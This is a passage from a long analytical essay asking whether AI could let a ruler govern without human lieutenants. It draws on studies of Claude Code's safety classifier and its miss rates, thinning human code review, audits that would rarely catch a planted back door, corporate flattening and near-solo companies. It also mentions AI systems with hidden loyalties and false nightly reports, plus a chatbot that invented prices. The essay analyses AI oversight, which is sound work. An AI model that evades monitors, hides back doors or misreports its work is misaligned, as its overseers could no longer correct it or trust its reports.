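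New users let the agent act without asking for approval about 20% of the time, while the most experienced users did so more than 40% of the time. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, 9% of the time compared with 5% for new users. They had stopped approving every action and instead intervened when something looked wrong, much as Alfred Sloan dealt with exceptions at General Motors.

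Anthropic concluded that people gave its models less freedom than the models could handle. But at the time, Claude Code required users to approve each action by default, according to the study itself (reprinted by The Greek Courier, 2026). Part of the trend may therefore be people changing a setting they disliked.

Newer figures suggest that those approvals provided little oversight. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97% of the agent's requests to act but rejected 39% of its proposed plans. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. In August 2026, Anthropic began replacing manual approval with an AI classifier as the default. The classifier allows safe actions and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own systems. After a block, the agent usually finds a safer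 way to proceed or asks the user for permission. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval.

Before the change, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers and replaced one request in each tester's session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 13.6% of these commands, while the classifier blocked 89% of them. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests, so real reviewers tire, as Turan assumed in the simulation.

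The testers caught six of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier missed, so using both would have raised the share of dangerous commands caught only from 89.0% to 89.6%. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this result, and people working on their own code might have taken more care than the paid testers did.

The programmer Simon Willison accepts that the classifier is better than constantly asking people for approval, but points out that it still let through 11% of the dangerous commands. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested the classifier by inserting harmful actions into records of real coding work. It missed 7% of them even after Anthropic had strengthened it. A ruler might accept that risk with his tax records, but not with orders to his guards. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to important systems.

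As people stop approving individual actions, they have more attention for choosing what the agent should do. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. People made most of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made most of the decisions about how to do it. The more a person knew about the subject, the more work Claude did per instruction. If that holds in government, an irrigation engineer would get more work from each instruction about canals than the ruler would, which gives the ruler a reason to keep the engineer. But experts may just assign larger jobs, in which case their knowledge does not explain the difference.

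### Agents in banks, hospitals and offices

*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) covers agents in software development and other fields. It draws on interviews with 20 teams that had built agents and a survey of the builders of 86 systems that organisations were using or piloting in 2025. Of the 60 survey respondents who answered a question about autonomy, 68% said their agent took at most ten steps before a person intervened. Of the 31 who answered a question about evaluation, which allowed more than one answer, 74% relied on people to check the results and 52% used an AI judge. Every interviewed team that used an AI judge also used human reviewers.

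The teams limited what agents could do on their own mainly because they did not trust the agents to work correctly every time. When asked about their main challenge, 38% of builders chose technical performance, 17% compliance and 3% governance. Sixteen of the 20 interviewed teams fixed the order of the work in advance. One agent prepared requests for medical insurance approval by looking up the patient's coverage, then reviewing the medical need, then identifying risks. Its builders might learn of a mistake only when the company lost money or a patient's treatment was delayed. Mistakes in much of government also surface late, since the effects of a bad appointment or a badly placed dam may take years to appear.

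A study of older agent systems supports their caution. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) had an AI model examine 95 failed runs. The original error typically occurred about a fifth of the way through. In 72% of the runs, the agents' own records contained evidence against the error before the failure, and in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. A person who checked early might have noticed the error, but so might a separate AI judge, which is one of the remedies Wang and colleagues recommend.

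Newer data have made the 2025 survey partly out of date. Claude Code's new default sets no fixed number of steps after which a person must intervene, so the ten-step limit no longer describes coding agents. The newer data do not cover insurance or personnel work, where a short limit may still be common. Human checks of finished work have lasted longer than the step limit. At Adobe, for example, agents now build and verify pricing pages for more than 90 countries, but engineers still receive the finished changes for review.

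### A company that doubled its output

How well such final reviews work depends on how much there is to read. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a medium-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of *pull requests* each engineer completed. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which a colleague usually reviews before it takes effect.

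By April 2026, the average developer was making 44 changes a month, up from 21. The share of changes that developers later undid did not rise. But the company was making 3.1 times as many changes with only 1.5 times as many reviewers. The table applies the study's percentages to every 100 changes before the increase and the corresponding 310 after it.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| All changes | 100 | 310 |
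| A person reviewed it and wrote a comment | 39 | 65 |
| A person approved it without comment | 50 | 146 |
| No person reviewed it | 11 | 99 |
| AI reviewed it (with or without a person) | 19 | 260 |

Human review did not keep up with the growth in changes. The number of reviews with a written comment rose by two-thirds, only slightly more than the number of reviewers, so each reviewer did about as much careful work as before. Silent approvals and AI reviews accounted for nearly all the growth, and the number of changes that no person reviewed rose ninefold. The slowest tenth of the changes that received careful human review took at least 73 hours from start to finish in 2026, up from about 63 before the increase.

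It is harder to tell whether human review became less necessary. The steady share of reverted changes suggests either that it did or that AI reviewers caught what people used to catch. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. The Decoder reports that Anthropic estimated an AI reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs that got past its existing checks and caused past incidents on claude.ai.

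However, developers revert a change only after someone notices a fault, and people were examining a smaller share of the code than before. A fault that did no visible harm for a year would not appear in these figures. The study is reasonable evidence that a company can manage ordinary mistakes with much less human review per change, but it is almost no evidence about back doors, because whoever planted one would make sure nobody had a reason to revert it.

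The study also found that AI let managers do more of the kind of work their subordinates do. Managers who adopted it increased their output of code changes by about 86%, compared with 27% to 42% for the ranks below them. In Emerson's terms, a superior who can do the work himself depends less on any one subordinate. But this company had unlimited AI tools and a lot of new code, and the gains in its older programs were small and uncertain. A state's tax and pension systems may be more like those older programs.

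### Whether anyone still understands the work

*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) surveyed 239 reviewers, of whom 77.8% had more code changes to review since AI-written ones became common. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most open-source changes people made with AI were closed without an explicit review. Among these, changes by contributors with little responsibility for the code got the least scrutiny, which is the opposite of the pattern for changes people made without AI.

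In some projects, people still review as often but less closely. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* examined more than 2,000 open-source code repositories maintained by AI developers and other organisations. From early 2024 to mid-2026, people consistently reviewed about 80% of changes with no trace of AI, but the number of comments they wrote per thousand lines fell by more than half. For changes with traces of AI, the comment rate fell to 36% of its earlier level.

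Staff at the leading laboratories describe something similar. The paper quotes OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam as writing, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". Fortune (2026) reports that by mid-August 2026 the median OpenAI researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day to run agents. At Anthropic, human review is now the limit on how fast the company can produce code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

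The paper proposes that independent auditors choose pieces of a laboratory's work and question the people responsible, who must explain them without AI help. If they cannot, the laboratory pauses any release that depends on that work. The chance of finding at least one failure is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ,

where p is the share of work that nobody adequately understands and n is the number of random audits. If p is a quarter, 17 audits give a 99% chance, whether the laboratory has produced a thousand pieces of work or a million.

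A ruler could use such audits to find out whether his engineers still understood his systems, and the effort would not grow with the number of systems. But random audits detect widespread ignorance much better than a single betrayal. If one piece of work in 10,000 contained a hidden back door, 17 audits would have less than a 0.2% chance of picking it. The auditors would also have to be as expert as the engineers, so the ruler would have to trust them too.

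The paper found no literature on scaling human oversight to large volumes of AI output, and no documented use of scalable oversight protocols in production at leading laboratories. Both findings need qualifying. Turan's simulation addresses how to ration a reviewer's attention, but on a far smaller scale than a laboratory's output, and He and colleagues call the allocation of human attention across AI output an open question. AI overseers are already in everyday use. Claude Code's classifier is one, and AI reviewers check most changes at the company that He and colleagues studied. These systems are far simpler than debate or recursive reward modelling, and the second finding still looks right for those methods.

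### Needed, or only required

People may still supervise agents because the agents need it, or only because products and rules require it. Claude Code's change of default is the best available test. When the product asked people to approve each action, they mostly did so without reading, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the classifier. The two groups of users may have differed in other ways, but the figures give little support to the idea that agents needed a person to approve each action.

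Legal rules will keep some human supervisors in place whether or not they are needed. The EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand what the systems can and cannot do. Dhanorkar and colleagues expect this duty to clash with the shortcuts that developers take. A dictator could repeal such a law, so supervisors who remain only because of it are not evidence that he would need lieutenants.

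Other kinds of supervision look more necessary. Claude Code's users choose to reject 39% of its plans and to interrupt it more as they gain experience. The builders in the 2025 survey limited their agents mostly because they were concerned about reliability. Even inside Anthropic, AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training new models, according to Globaia's summary of an August to October 2026 review by the independent evaluator METR.

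A person may reject a plan because it would not work, or because it would work but is not what they want. More capable AI should propose fewer unworkable plans, but people would still reject some workable ones unless the AI also learned what they wanted.

Suppose a ruler's AI systems propose 1,000 plans a day and he would reject 39% of them, as Claude Code's users do. If he had time to read only 200 and the other 800 went ahead unread, 312 of the unread plans would be ones he would have rejected. A lieutenant could read them for him, but would sometimes approve plans that the lieutenant wanted and the ruler did not. An AI system that had learned the ruler's preferences might do better, but the usage data do not show how many of the 312 it would catch.

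## Company data on thinner management

Large companies employ managers to read, check and correct work that the owner has no time to review. Like a ruler, the owner depends on delegates who know more about their own departments than he does. If AI let companies run well with far fewer managers, a ruler might also need far fewer lieutenants.

Company owners, however, have much less to fear from their delegates than rulers do. A sales director who wants the owner's job cannot have the owner arrested. If the owner dismisses the director, courts will enforce the contract and police will remove a director who refuses to leave. An owner can therefore put one manager in charge of half the company if that is efficient, but a ruler would take a serious risk by giving one general half the army. An owner also has less reason than a ruler to replace a good manager with a machine that is no better. Company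 data are most useful for judging how much of a manager's work AI can take over in settings where betrayal is not fatal.

### Counting layers from résumés

Ewens and Giroud (2025), in *Corporate Hierarchy*, estimated the number of management layers in 3,128 US public companies from the online résumés of nearly seven million employees. Companies rarely publish organisation charts, so they inferred the layers from how people changed jobs:

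1. They merged similar job titles within a company into roles.
2. They ranked the roles by how people moved between them. If many analysts become associates and few associates become analysts, associates rank higher.
3. They grouped roles that were hard to rank against each other, because people moved sideways between them, and counted each group as a layer.

The average company had about ten layers. To measure the effect of AI, Ewens and Giroud compared each company with itself over time. A company had fewer layers when a larger share of its job advertisements asked for AI skills. Their main estimate implies that a company with ten layers would lose about 0.3 of a layer if that share rose by five percentage points.

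This is weak evidence. The estimates are statistically significant only at the 10% level, and Ewens and Giroud call the tests underpowered because only 18% of companies changed their number of management layers between 2016 and 2023. Three-quarters of those changes were increases. The average number of layers still fell, probably in large part because the sample included different companies by the end.

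Management layers may also be worth their cost. Companies with more layers were more profitable than others of similar size in the same industry, though they earned less revenue per employee. Drug companies increased their layers by about 4% after the pandemic began, when they faced harder problems and expected more demand. The increase fits Garicano's theory that extra layers supply people who can solve unusual problems, and suggests that a ruler might want more lieutenants in a crisis.

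### Companies that hired AI specialists

In *Firm Investments in Artificial Intelligence Technologies and Changes in Workforce Composition* (2022), Babina, Fedyk and colleagues found a clearer pattern in earlier data. They used résumés to measure how the share of staff with AI skills at each US public company changed between 2010 and 2018. They left out technology companies, which often build AI for others.

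On average, nearly 70% of employees were in junior or non-supervisory jobs, 20% were in middle management and 11% were in senior management. If a company's share of AI workers grew by one standard deviation more than another's, its junior share rose by about 1.6 percentage points relative to the other company, and its middle and senior management shares each fell by about 0.8 points. In a company of 10,000 people, that is about 80 fewer middle managers out of 2,000 and 80 fewer senior managers out of 1,100.

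The number of managers can rise even as their share of the staff falls, if the company is growing, and companies that invested in AI tended to grow. For example, if a company with 1,000 employees grows by 10% while managers fall from 31% to 29.4% of its staff, the number of managers rises from 310 to 323.

Several checks support the view that AI investment caused the change. The estimates barely changed when Babina and colleagues allowed for differences in companies' size, industry, location and sales growth. To isolate differences in AI investment unrelated to companies' plans for their managers, they also looked at how many graduates of universities with strong AI research each company already employed in 2010. Having many of these graduates made it easier to recruit AI specialists when demand for them took off. Companies with this advantage also became flatter, even after allowing for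 the universities' general prestige and strength in other computer science. But such companies might also have been quicker to adopt other new ways of organising work.

The study covers prediction software from before 2019, not agents that can assign and check work. Companies that invested in AI also hired more educated staff, and the share of employees without a college education fell by about 7 percentage points. These companies may have needed fewer managers because their staff could solve more problems alone. A ruler who did the same would have fewer supervisors but more specialists, some of whom might be hard to replace.

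Other technologies have affected hierarchies in opposite ways. Babina and colleagues summarise work by Bloom and others (2014) as showing that information technology lets workers and junior managers handle more problems themselves, while communication technology reduces their autonomy and moves decisions towards the top. AI can do both. A provincial governor could ask an AI system for advice instead of asking the capital, and the ruler could use the same system to follow what happens in every district and send orders directly. The first use would give the governor more power and the second less, but either could remove a layer of officials between the governor and the ruler.

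### Larger teams and their costs

The polling company Gallup has asked US managers how many people report to them. Harter's *Span of Control* gives an average of 12.1 in 2025, up from 10.9 in 2024 and nearly 50% higher than in 2013. But the median has stayed at five or six, because a small number of very large teams account for the increase. Now 13% of managers have at least 25 people reporting to them, while two-thirds still have fewer than ten.

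Some 97% of managers also do some of the same kind of work as their staff, and the typical manager spends 40% of their time on it. Managers who spend more than that are less engaged in their jobs, especially those with larger teams. Gallup found that managers' engagement worldwide fell from 31% in 2022 to 22% in 2025. Larger teams cannot fully explain the decline, because engagement has fallen among US managers with teams of every size.

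Harter's figures also suggest why human teams are hard to enlarge. Among employees who strongly agreed that they had received meaningful feedback in the past week, about seven in ten were highly engaged, regardless of team size. Among the others, one in four were. Harter recommends 15 to 30 minutes of such conversation with each person every week. This takes three to six hours for a manager with 12 people and 12.5 to 25 hours for a manager with 50.

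AI agents do not need encouragement, so a ruler who replaced officials with agents would avoid this problem, but he might still face another. *The megamanager era* (Lichtenberg, 2026) argues that managers with large teams have less time to coach junior staff, and that flatter companies have fewer posts in which people can learn to lead. A ruler who removed the middle ranks would likewise have fewer experienced deputies who could replace a minister he wanted to dismiss, so in Emerson's terms he would depend more on the ministers he had.

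### Amazon, Meta and Block

Some companies are assigning more employees to each manager. Nolan (2025) reports in *AI is already upending the corporate org chart* that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, has been doing this, arguing that middle managers can slow the company down and weaken people's sense of responsibility for their work. Meta went much further in its new applied AI engineering division, which Lichtenberg says has 50 employees per manager, roughly double what people once considered the limit. A higher ratio does not show whether a team works better, or whether someone without the title of manager now does part of the manager's job.

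The payments company Block cut about 4,000 jobs, or 40% of its workforce, in February 2026. Its head, Jack Dorsey, and the investor Roelof Botha wrote, "Hierarchy and middle management impede information flow," according to Payments Dive. Dorsey cofounded Block and chairs its board, so he is more like a ruler than most chief executives.

Dorsey and Botha, in *From Hierarchy to Intelligence*, trace hierarchy back to the Roman army, which had to coordinate thousands of soldiers over long distances with limited communication. They plan for an AI model of the whole company to hold the information that managers used to collect and pass on. According to Torniai, in *Intelligence Over Hierarchy*, the company would have no permanent layer of middle managers. Some employees would build and run things, others would take charge of a particular result for a set period, and "player-coaches" would train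 people while still doing the work themselves. The newsletter Savvy Monk reports that Dorsey wants two or three layers between himself and every employee, down from five.

By August 2026, Dorsey was saying that AI helped Block develop and release products faster despite the cuts, and that other businesses could do the same (Adams 2026, *Block's Dorsey evangelizes AI reorganization for financial services*). Block's earnings that quarter also beat Wall Street's estimates. Both signs are encouraging, but Dorsey is judging his own decision, and six months is too short to learn whether the company lost knowledge it will need later. A smaller wage bill might also have raised earnings, whether or not AI had taken over any managers' work.

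Nick South of Boston Consulting Group, however, told Nolan that AI agents will first replace people who carry out routine work, and that companies will need more people to coordinate the agents. Rob Levin of McKinsey described a client at which two or three people can manage 50 to 100 agents, which works out to between 17 and 50 agents per person. At that rate, a ruler with a million agents would need at least 20,000 people to manage them. The ratio comes from an early example given by a consultant who advises companies on AI, and the number of agents per person could rise quickly.

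### Other reasons to cut managers

Companies were becoming flatter long before they could use AI agents. Ewens and Giroud cite surveys of about 300 large US companies between 1986 and 1999 that show the top of the hierarchy flattening. In an earlier version of their paper, they also found that companies facing stronger competition had flatter hierarchies.

A company may also lose management layers because it is doing less business. Caliendo, Monte and Rossi-Hansberg found in *The Anatomy of French Production Hierarchies* that French manufacturers were more likely to add a layer when the value they produced rose, and to drop one when it fell. Many technology companies hired heavily during the pandemic. When interest rates then rose, borrowing cost more and investors wanted profits sooner, so these companies had reason to cut staff even without better AI. Briefly's *Middle managers have bigger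 teams than ever* attributes the recent growth in team sizes to cost cutting, leaner bureaucracy and slow hiring.

Executives may still prefer to say that AI has made 4,000 jobs unnecessary, because that sounds forward-looking and avoids admitting that they hired 4,000 people too many. *Tech companies are overhauling company structures to justify AI spending* (Rogelberg, 2026) describes another motive, with companies reorganising partly to show that their investment in AI was worthwhile. In December, *Jack Dorsey despidos* (Qué!, 2026) was still reporting Dorsey's complaint about slow information, which would be a reason to remove managers even in a company without AI.

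*A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs* (Kharazian, Simon and Stevens, 2026) linked AI spending to workforce records for 21,559 US companies. Those that spent the most increased their employment by about 10% after adopting AI, and their entry-level staff by 12%. Employment did not change significantly at companies that spent little. AI may not have caused the growth, since successful companies may have more money to spend on it. Total employment can also rise while the number of managers falls. But the results are a reason not to accept a company's word alone that AI explains a layoff.

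### Fewer delegates or stronger ones

Even if AI did cause a cut, it could affect the remaining managers in different ways. Suppose Block's remaining 6,000 employees could be organized in one of three structures. In each of the first two, every manager, including Dorsey, has the same number of direct reports. The third removes the same layers as the second, but Dorsey still has only four direct reports.

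| Structure | Managers below Dorsey | People reporting to Dorsey | Employees in each of their branches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five layers, teams of 4 | 1,470 | 4 | 1,500 |
| Two layers, teams of 18 | 340 | 18 | 340 |
| Two layers, teams of 38 below the top four | 160 | 4 | 1,500 |

The third structure has the fewest managers, but its top four are at least as powerful as before. Each still runs a quarter of the company, with far fewer managers underneath who might object to an order or warn Dorsey about it. Under the second structure, Dorsey has 18 deputies to supervise, but each controls only about an eighteenth of the company. Counting layers or managers would not show whether a boss had weakened or strengthened his deputies.

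Some companies have combined senior jobs. Nolan reports that the drug company Moderna put technology and human resources under one executive, partly because it expected AI to do some of the work. At Block, Amrita Ahuja is both chief financial officer and chief operating officer. According to Savvy Monk, Dorsey's plan also lets the people responsible for particular results draw on whatever resources they need, so they may have considerable authority without being called managers.

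Eva Selenko, a professor of work psychology, told Nolan that people at the top will not give up power even if AI could do part of their jobs. She expects less powerful employees to bear most of the change. If a ruler let his ministers decide which posts to automate, they would have the same reason to spare their own. A company's owner could replace managers who did this, but a ruler who wanted to remove his ministers would first have to consider whether they controlled enough of the state to remove him.

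## Companies run by one or two people

The companies that cut their managers kept thousands of other employees. Some founders have instead tried to run a company without hiring anyone. A founder who really ran a large business alone would be good evidence that a ruler could do without lieutenants.

In early 2024, Sam Altman of OpenAI told the Reddit co-founder Alexis Ohanian that he and other technology chief executives had a betting pool on when the first one-person billion-dollar company would appear, according to PYMNTS's *The One-Person Billion-Dollar Company Is Here*. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, later predicted 2026. It is unclear from either prediction whether the billion refers to the company's valuation or its annual sales. In the technology business, a "billion-dollar company" usually means one that investors value at a billion dollars, but the best-known claimant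 has a billion dollars in annual sales without that valuation.

### Medvi and the people behind it

Matthew Gallagher started Medvi from his Los Angeles home in September 2024 with $20,000 and more than a dozen AI tools. It sells weight-loss drugs online, mostly compounded versions that pharmacies mix as alternatives to the approved brands. The New York Times checked the company's accounts and reported sales of $401 million in 2025, a net profit margin of 16.2% and projected sales of $1.8 billion for 2026. Medvi had two employees, Gallagher and his brother Elliot. Because it has no official valuation and had a second employee, it doesn't fulfill Altman's prediction of a one-person billion-dollar company as usually understood.

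Medvi's 2025 sales work out to $200 million per employee, compared with about $1 million at its larger competitor Hims & Hers, which had revenue of $2.4 billion and 2,442 employees. But Medvi's profit margin implies that it spent about $336 million that year, and two salaries would account for little of that. Buntz (2026), in *The New York Times spotlighted MEDVi*, and PYMNTS describe who else did the work.

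| Work | Who or what did it |
|---|---|
| Decisions about the business | Gallagher and his brother |
| Software and website | AI tools and contract engineers |
| Advertising | AI tools, outside agencies and affiliate marketers |
| Customer service | AI tools |
| Managing accounts | Contract account managers |
| Prescribing | Doctors working through OpenLoop Health |
| Supplying and shipping drugs | Pharmacies and shippers arranged by CareValidate and OpenLoop |
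| Following medical regulations | CareValidate and OpenLoop |

AI replaced some employees that a company of this size would normally have, especially in customer service. It also made mistakes that only Gallagher was there to fix. Medvi's chatbot invented products and drug prices, and he honoured the prices. An invented price costs a shop a little money, but if a ruler's system announced an amnesty he had never approved, he would have to release the prisoners or publicly retract it.

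Forrester's *Beware The Magical Two-Person, $1 Billion AI-Driven Startup* proposes a stricter test, under which AI has replaced employees only if it does their work the day after they are laid off. Medvi fails this test for medical and pharmacy work, because doctors and pharmacists employed elsewhere still do it.

### What the outside firms did

Gallagher still had a principal-agent problem when he used outside firms. On April 3, 2026, Buntz found more than 5,000 active Medvi advertisements on Meta's platforms, many under the names of doctors who apparently did not exist. Gallagher told Business Insider that "maybe 30%" of Medvi's advertising went through affiliates, outside marketers paid for the customers they bring in. He said the company tried to take down advertisements with undisclosed AI doctors when it found them. One person spending a minute on each would need about 83 hours to read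 5,000 advertisements. After Business Insider raised the matter with Gallagher, the number of active advertisements fell to about 2,800.

Gallagher may not have minded what the affiliate marketers did. He publicly compared the fake doctors to stock photographs, and he acknowledged that Medvi's own first website had used AI-generated photographs and swapped faces in before-and-after pictures. If he didn't mind, the affiliates served his aims and gave the company someone to blame. A ruler could likewise use contractors for work he wants done but would rather deny having ordered.

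The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had already sent Medvi a warning letter on February 20. The FDA objected that a Medvi website falsely suggested that the company made the drugs and that the FDA had approved or evaluated them. It warned that it could seize products or seek an injunction. In April, Medvi responded that the website belonged to an affiliate marketing agency and that the company had never received a letter. Buntz points out that the FDA addressed the letter to Medvi by name and used the company's email address.

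Other companies received such letters too. Venable's *FDA's Latest GLP 1 Crackdown* (2026) describes the 30 announced on March 3, and Bloomberg Government's *FDA Warns Companies Over Misleading Claims of GLP-1 Copycats* (2026) reports another 25 to other sellers in June. The business of selling these drugs depends on how the FDA interprets the law, which generally forbids pharmacies to copy approved drugs except in circumstances such as a shortage. By February 2025, the agency had declared the shortages of the two main drugs over. Many sellers then added ingredients such as vitamin B12 and argued that the result was not a copy. On April 1, 2026, the FDA said that such a product may still be a copy unless the prescriber documents a significant difference for the particular patient.

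Medvi and its partners also face lawsuits, none of which has yet established wrongdoing:

- A customer who bought weight-loss tablets through Medvi sued OpenLoop and the pharmacy Triad Rx in November 2025, alleging that the drug cannot work as a pill. Medvi is not a defendant.
- A class action filed against Medvi in March 2026 accuses it of benefiting from affiliates' spam. It seeks $1,000 per email for at least 100,000 people, which comes to at least $100 million. Medvi's 2025 profit was about $65 million.
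- Medvi failed to appear in an earlier federal case, brought in May 2025 under a law on telephone marketing. The plaintiff later dropped it.

In January 2026, a hacker broke into OpenLoop's systems and claimed to have taken the records of about 1.6 million patients. OpenLoop has confirmed that the breach affected at least 68,160 patients in Texas, and it now faces class actions of its own. Gallagher could choose his medical partner, but he did not run its security, and a founder with no technical staff is badly placed to inspect that security.

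According to the complaint about the tablets, Medvi is one of at least a dozen nearly identical online shops that sell through OpenLoop. If OpenLoop's sales came equally from a dozen shops, losing one would cut them by about 8%. A shop that lost OpenLoop would have to find new doctors and pharmacies for every patient it had sent there. In Emerson's terms, each shop would then depend on OpenLoop far more than OpenLoop depends on it. Medvi reduces this imbalance by also using CareValidate and by controlling its own brand and checkout.

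### How many businesses have no employees

Medvi is one unusual company, but businesses without employees seem to be growing. The payments company Stripe found that between 2023 and 2025, the number of solo businesses earning over $1 million a year more than doubled and the number earning over $10 million nearly tripled. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Why Hire Employees?*, thousands of solo businesses now earn over $1 million a year.

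Solo businesses are hard to identify. Tedeschi, Rama and Cruickshank (2026) explain in *The age of the solopreneur* that the US Census Bureau used to assume any business above a certain revenue had employees, and reclassified those that reported none. In 2022 it raised the thresholds, and the count of high-earning businesses without employees rose sharply. Some of the apparent growth since the 2010s therefore comes from the change in counting, though a comparison that starts in 2023 should avoid this problem.

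Stripe cannot tell whether a business has employees when it signs up, so its economists' case rests partly on Census Bureau figures. Applications to start a business have risen quickly since late 2024, but the number from businesses likely to hire within two years has stayed fairly stable. The bureau estimates that likelihood from factors such as the industry and whether the applicant plans to pay wages. The additional applications are therefore probably for solo businesses, some of which may never trade.

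Tedeschi and colleagues also looked for signs that the new businesses were fraudulent or inactive, and found the opposite. The share of businesses that took in $1 million within a year of joining Stripe was about 30% higher for those that joined in 2025 than in 2023. This figure includes businesses with employees, so it shows that new companies are growing faster, but not that solo ones are.

The gains have gone mostly to the most successful founders. Stripe's *Solo founding is at an all-time high* covers start-ups that used its incorporation service. The median solo founder's revenue in the first six months fell by 23% in 2025, while revenue at the top decile rose by 19%. Top-decile founders made about 34 times as much as the median founder four years ago and 61 times as much in 2025. The fall in the median suggests that AI has not made it easy for anyone to run a company alone, although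 easier entry may instead have lowered the median by drawing in many weaker founders. A ruler's chances of governing alone may likewise depend on whether he resembles the most successful founders.

International Business Times' *The Next Million-Dollar Company Could Have Just One Employee* (2026) notes that Stripe does not credit AI with all the growth. A business with no employees can also use a lot of paid help. Gusto's *Solopreneurs Thrive with Strong Salaries and Staying Power* observes that solo businesses can quickly add such help when work comes in, without committing to employ anyone long term. Medvi could have passed for a solo business if Gallagher had not hired his brother, no matter how many doctors prescribed its drugs.

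Rembrand Koning of Harvard Business School analysed 50,000 start-ups and found that those centred on AI had 25% fewer employees on average than conventional ones. At that rate, a start-up that would otherwise have had 20 employees would have 15, which is still far from a one-person company.

### A company with one employee

Ben Broca, who also goes by Ben Cera, has come closer than Gallagher to running a company alone. He founded Polsia in December 2025 to sell AI that runs other people's companies. The AI builds a product, fixes bugs, answers customers and buys advertising, then emails the owner each night about what it has done and will do next. By July 2026 Polsia had about 10,000 paying customers and expected $10 million in revenue for the year.

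Polsia, which Broca describes as having "one human" and "zero employees", raised $30 million at a $250 million valuation, Chowdhry reports in *Polsia*. The newsletter Cutting through the Noise could find no higher valuation for a truly solo company. That is a quarter of the $1 billion Altman predicted, and no later claimant has clearly reached that figure alone. Broca used his own product to prepare fundraising documents and brief investors, and joined only the final calls.

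In *The one-person unicorn* (Garfinkle, 2026), Broca says he has an outsourced "virtual team". A law firm acts as his general counsel, and a company that provides infrastructure for AI agents does the work of an engineering team. He argues that these firms want his business to grow as large as possible because they earn more when it does. That makes them better aligned with him than a salaried employee might be, but only on matters that affect how much he pays them. A law firm with a rival client would also have reasons to want Polsia to do less well.

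Broca has a commercial reason not to hire, because each month without employees advertises what he sells. He admits that working alone has also become "almost like an odd performance", in which he wants to see how far he can go. He also likes making every decision himself. 凤凰网科技's *AI把创业门槛降到最低* (2026), a Chinese account of a Wall Street Journal report, reports that he believes compromise leads to mediocre results. Polsia therefore shows that one person can run a company of this size, but not that this is the most efficient way to run it. A ruler might accept some inefficiency for the same reasons, and also because subordinates could overthrow him.

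Polsia's main supplier was Anthropic, whose Claude models handled customers' requests. Anthropic charges by usage, and Polsia's founder, Broca, was losing money on many customers because of its fees, so he switched to a free, open Chinese model. His experience supports both sides of the argument about dependence. He had no staff but still depended on a supplier, though he could replace it without having to persuade any employees.

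### Renting what a ruler needs

Gallagher and Broca depend on many people, but mostly on people they could replace. A ruler might try to govern the same way, with no officials on paper, by renting security, courts and AI systems from outside firms instead of appointing a general, a chief justice and a minister for AI.

Emerson's definition of dependence does not distinguish employees from contractors. A contractor who commands a ruler's guards has authority over armed men or machines, so he is a lieutenant.

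Suppose a founder's supplier has a 5% chance of quitting in any year and takes two weeks to replace. On average, the founder loses one week of the supplier's services every ten years. If a ruler's hired guards have the same 5% chance of turning on him each year, he has a 40% chance of being attacked by them within ten years, and he may not survive to hire new ones.

A founder can sue a contractor who breaks a contract, but a lawsuit would not stop a ruler's guards from rebelling. In June 2023, the Wagner Group, a private military company that had fought for Russia in Ukraine, seized an army headquarters in Rostov and sent a column towards Moscow. Hiring several rival security firms would give a ruler alternatives, but he would have to stop them from joining forces. An armed firm is also harder to replace than a supplier such as a pharmacy, because it can fight to keep its contract.

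A ruler could hire outside judges more easily than outside guards. He could send commercial disputes to private arbitrators, which might also attract foreign investors. The arbitrators have no weapons, and if one rules badly, another can take the next case. However, he would still need guards to enforce the rulings. He would also be unlikely to let an outside judge decide whether a popular general had committed treason, since an acquittal could give his rivals a leader.

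AI systems fall somewhere between courts and guards. A ruler who used AI for tax forms or pension letters could do as Broca did and switch models when the supplier raised its prices. If he ran an open model on his own computers, a foreign supplier could not cut him off. But he would need people to run those computers, and the model might still have hidden loyalties. Broca could try a new model on his customers and switch back if they complained, but a ruler who tried one on his armed drones might not discover a fault until they stopped obeying him.

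Founders can also check an AI system's reports against outside evidence. If Polsia's nightly email gave a false account of a business, the owner could find out from the bank balance or from angry customers, who have no reason to protect the AI system. A frightened population gives a ruler much less honest feedback, so a state without officials could be failing for some time before he knew it.

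## Governments that rely on AI and on the people who run it

A founder can check an AI system's work against the company's bank balance. Governments use AI for work such as awarding contracts, catching corrupt officials and planning military operations, where mistakes surface more slowly and officials have more to gain from distorting the results. In four government cases, and one at Elon Musk's company xAI, much depended on the people who operated the systems.

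No leader in these cases tried to govern without staff, so the cases can show that operators mattered with the systems of the time, but not that a ruler with better systems would need them. The cases also became public largely because something went wrong, so operators probably cause trouble less often than the cases suggest. Only the Chinese case comes from an autocracy. In Albania and the United States, courts, elections and the press restrain leaders and expose misconduct, and a company's owner does not fear a coup.

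### Albania's minister without cousins

In September 2025 Edi Rama, Albania's prime minister, announced that an AI system named Diella would be the minister responsible for public contracts. He wanted to take decisions about contracts away from people who might favour their relatives. Diella had "no cousins, because cousins are a big issue in Albania", he said in Arab News' *Experts question Albania's AI-generated minister* (2025).

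Diella began in January 2025 as a chatbot on e-Albania, the government's website for public services. The National Agency for the Information Society (AKSHI) built it with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI, according to Pérez (2026) in *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción*.

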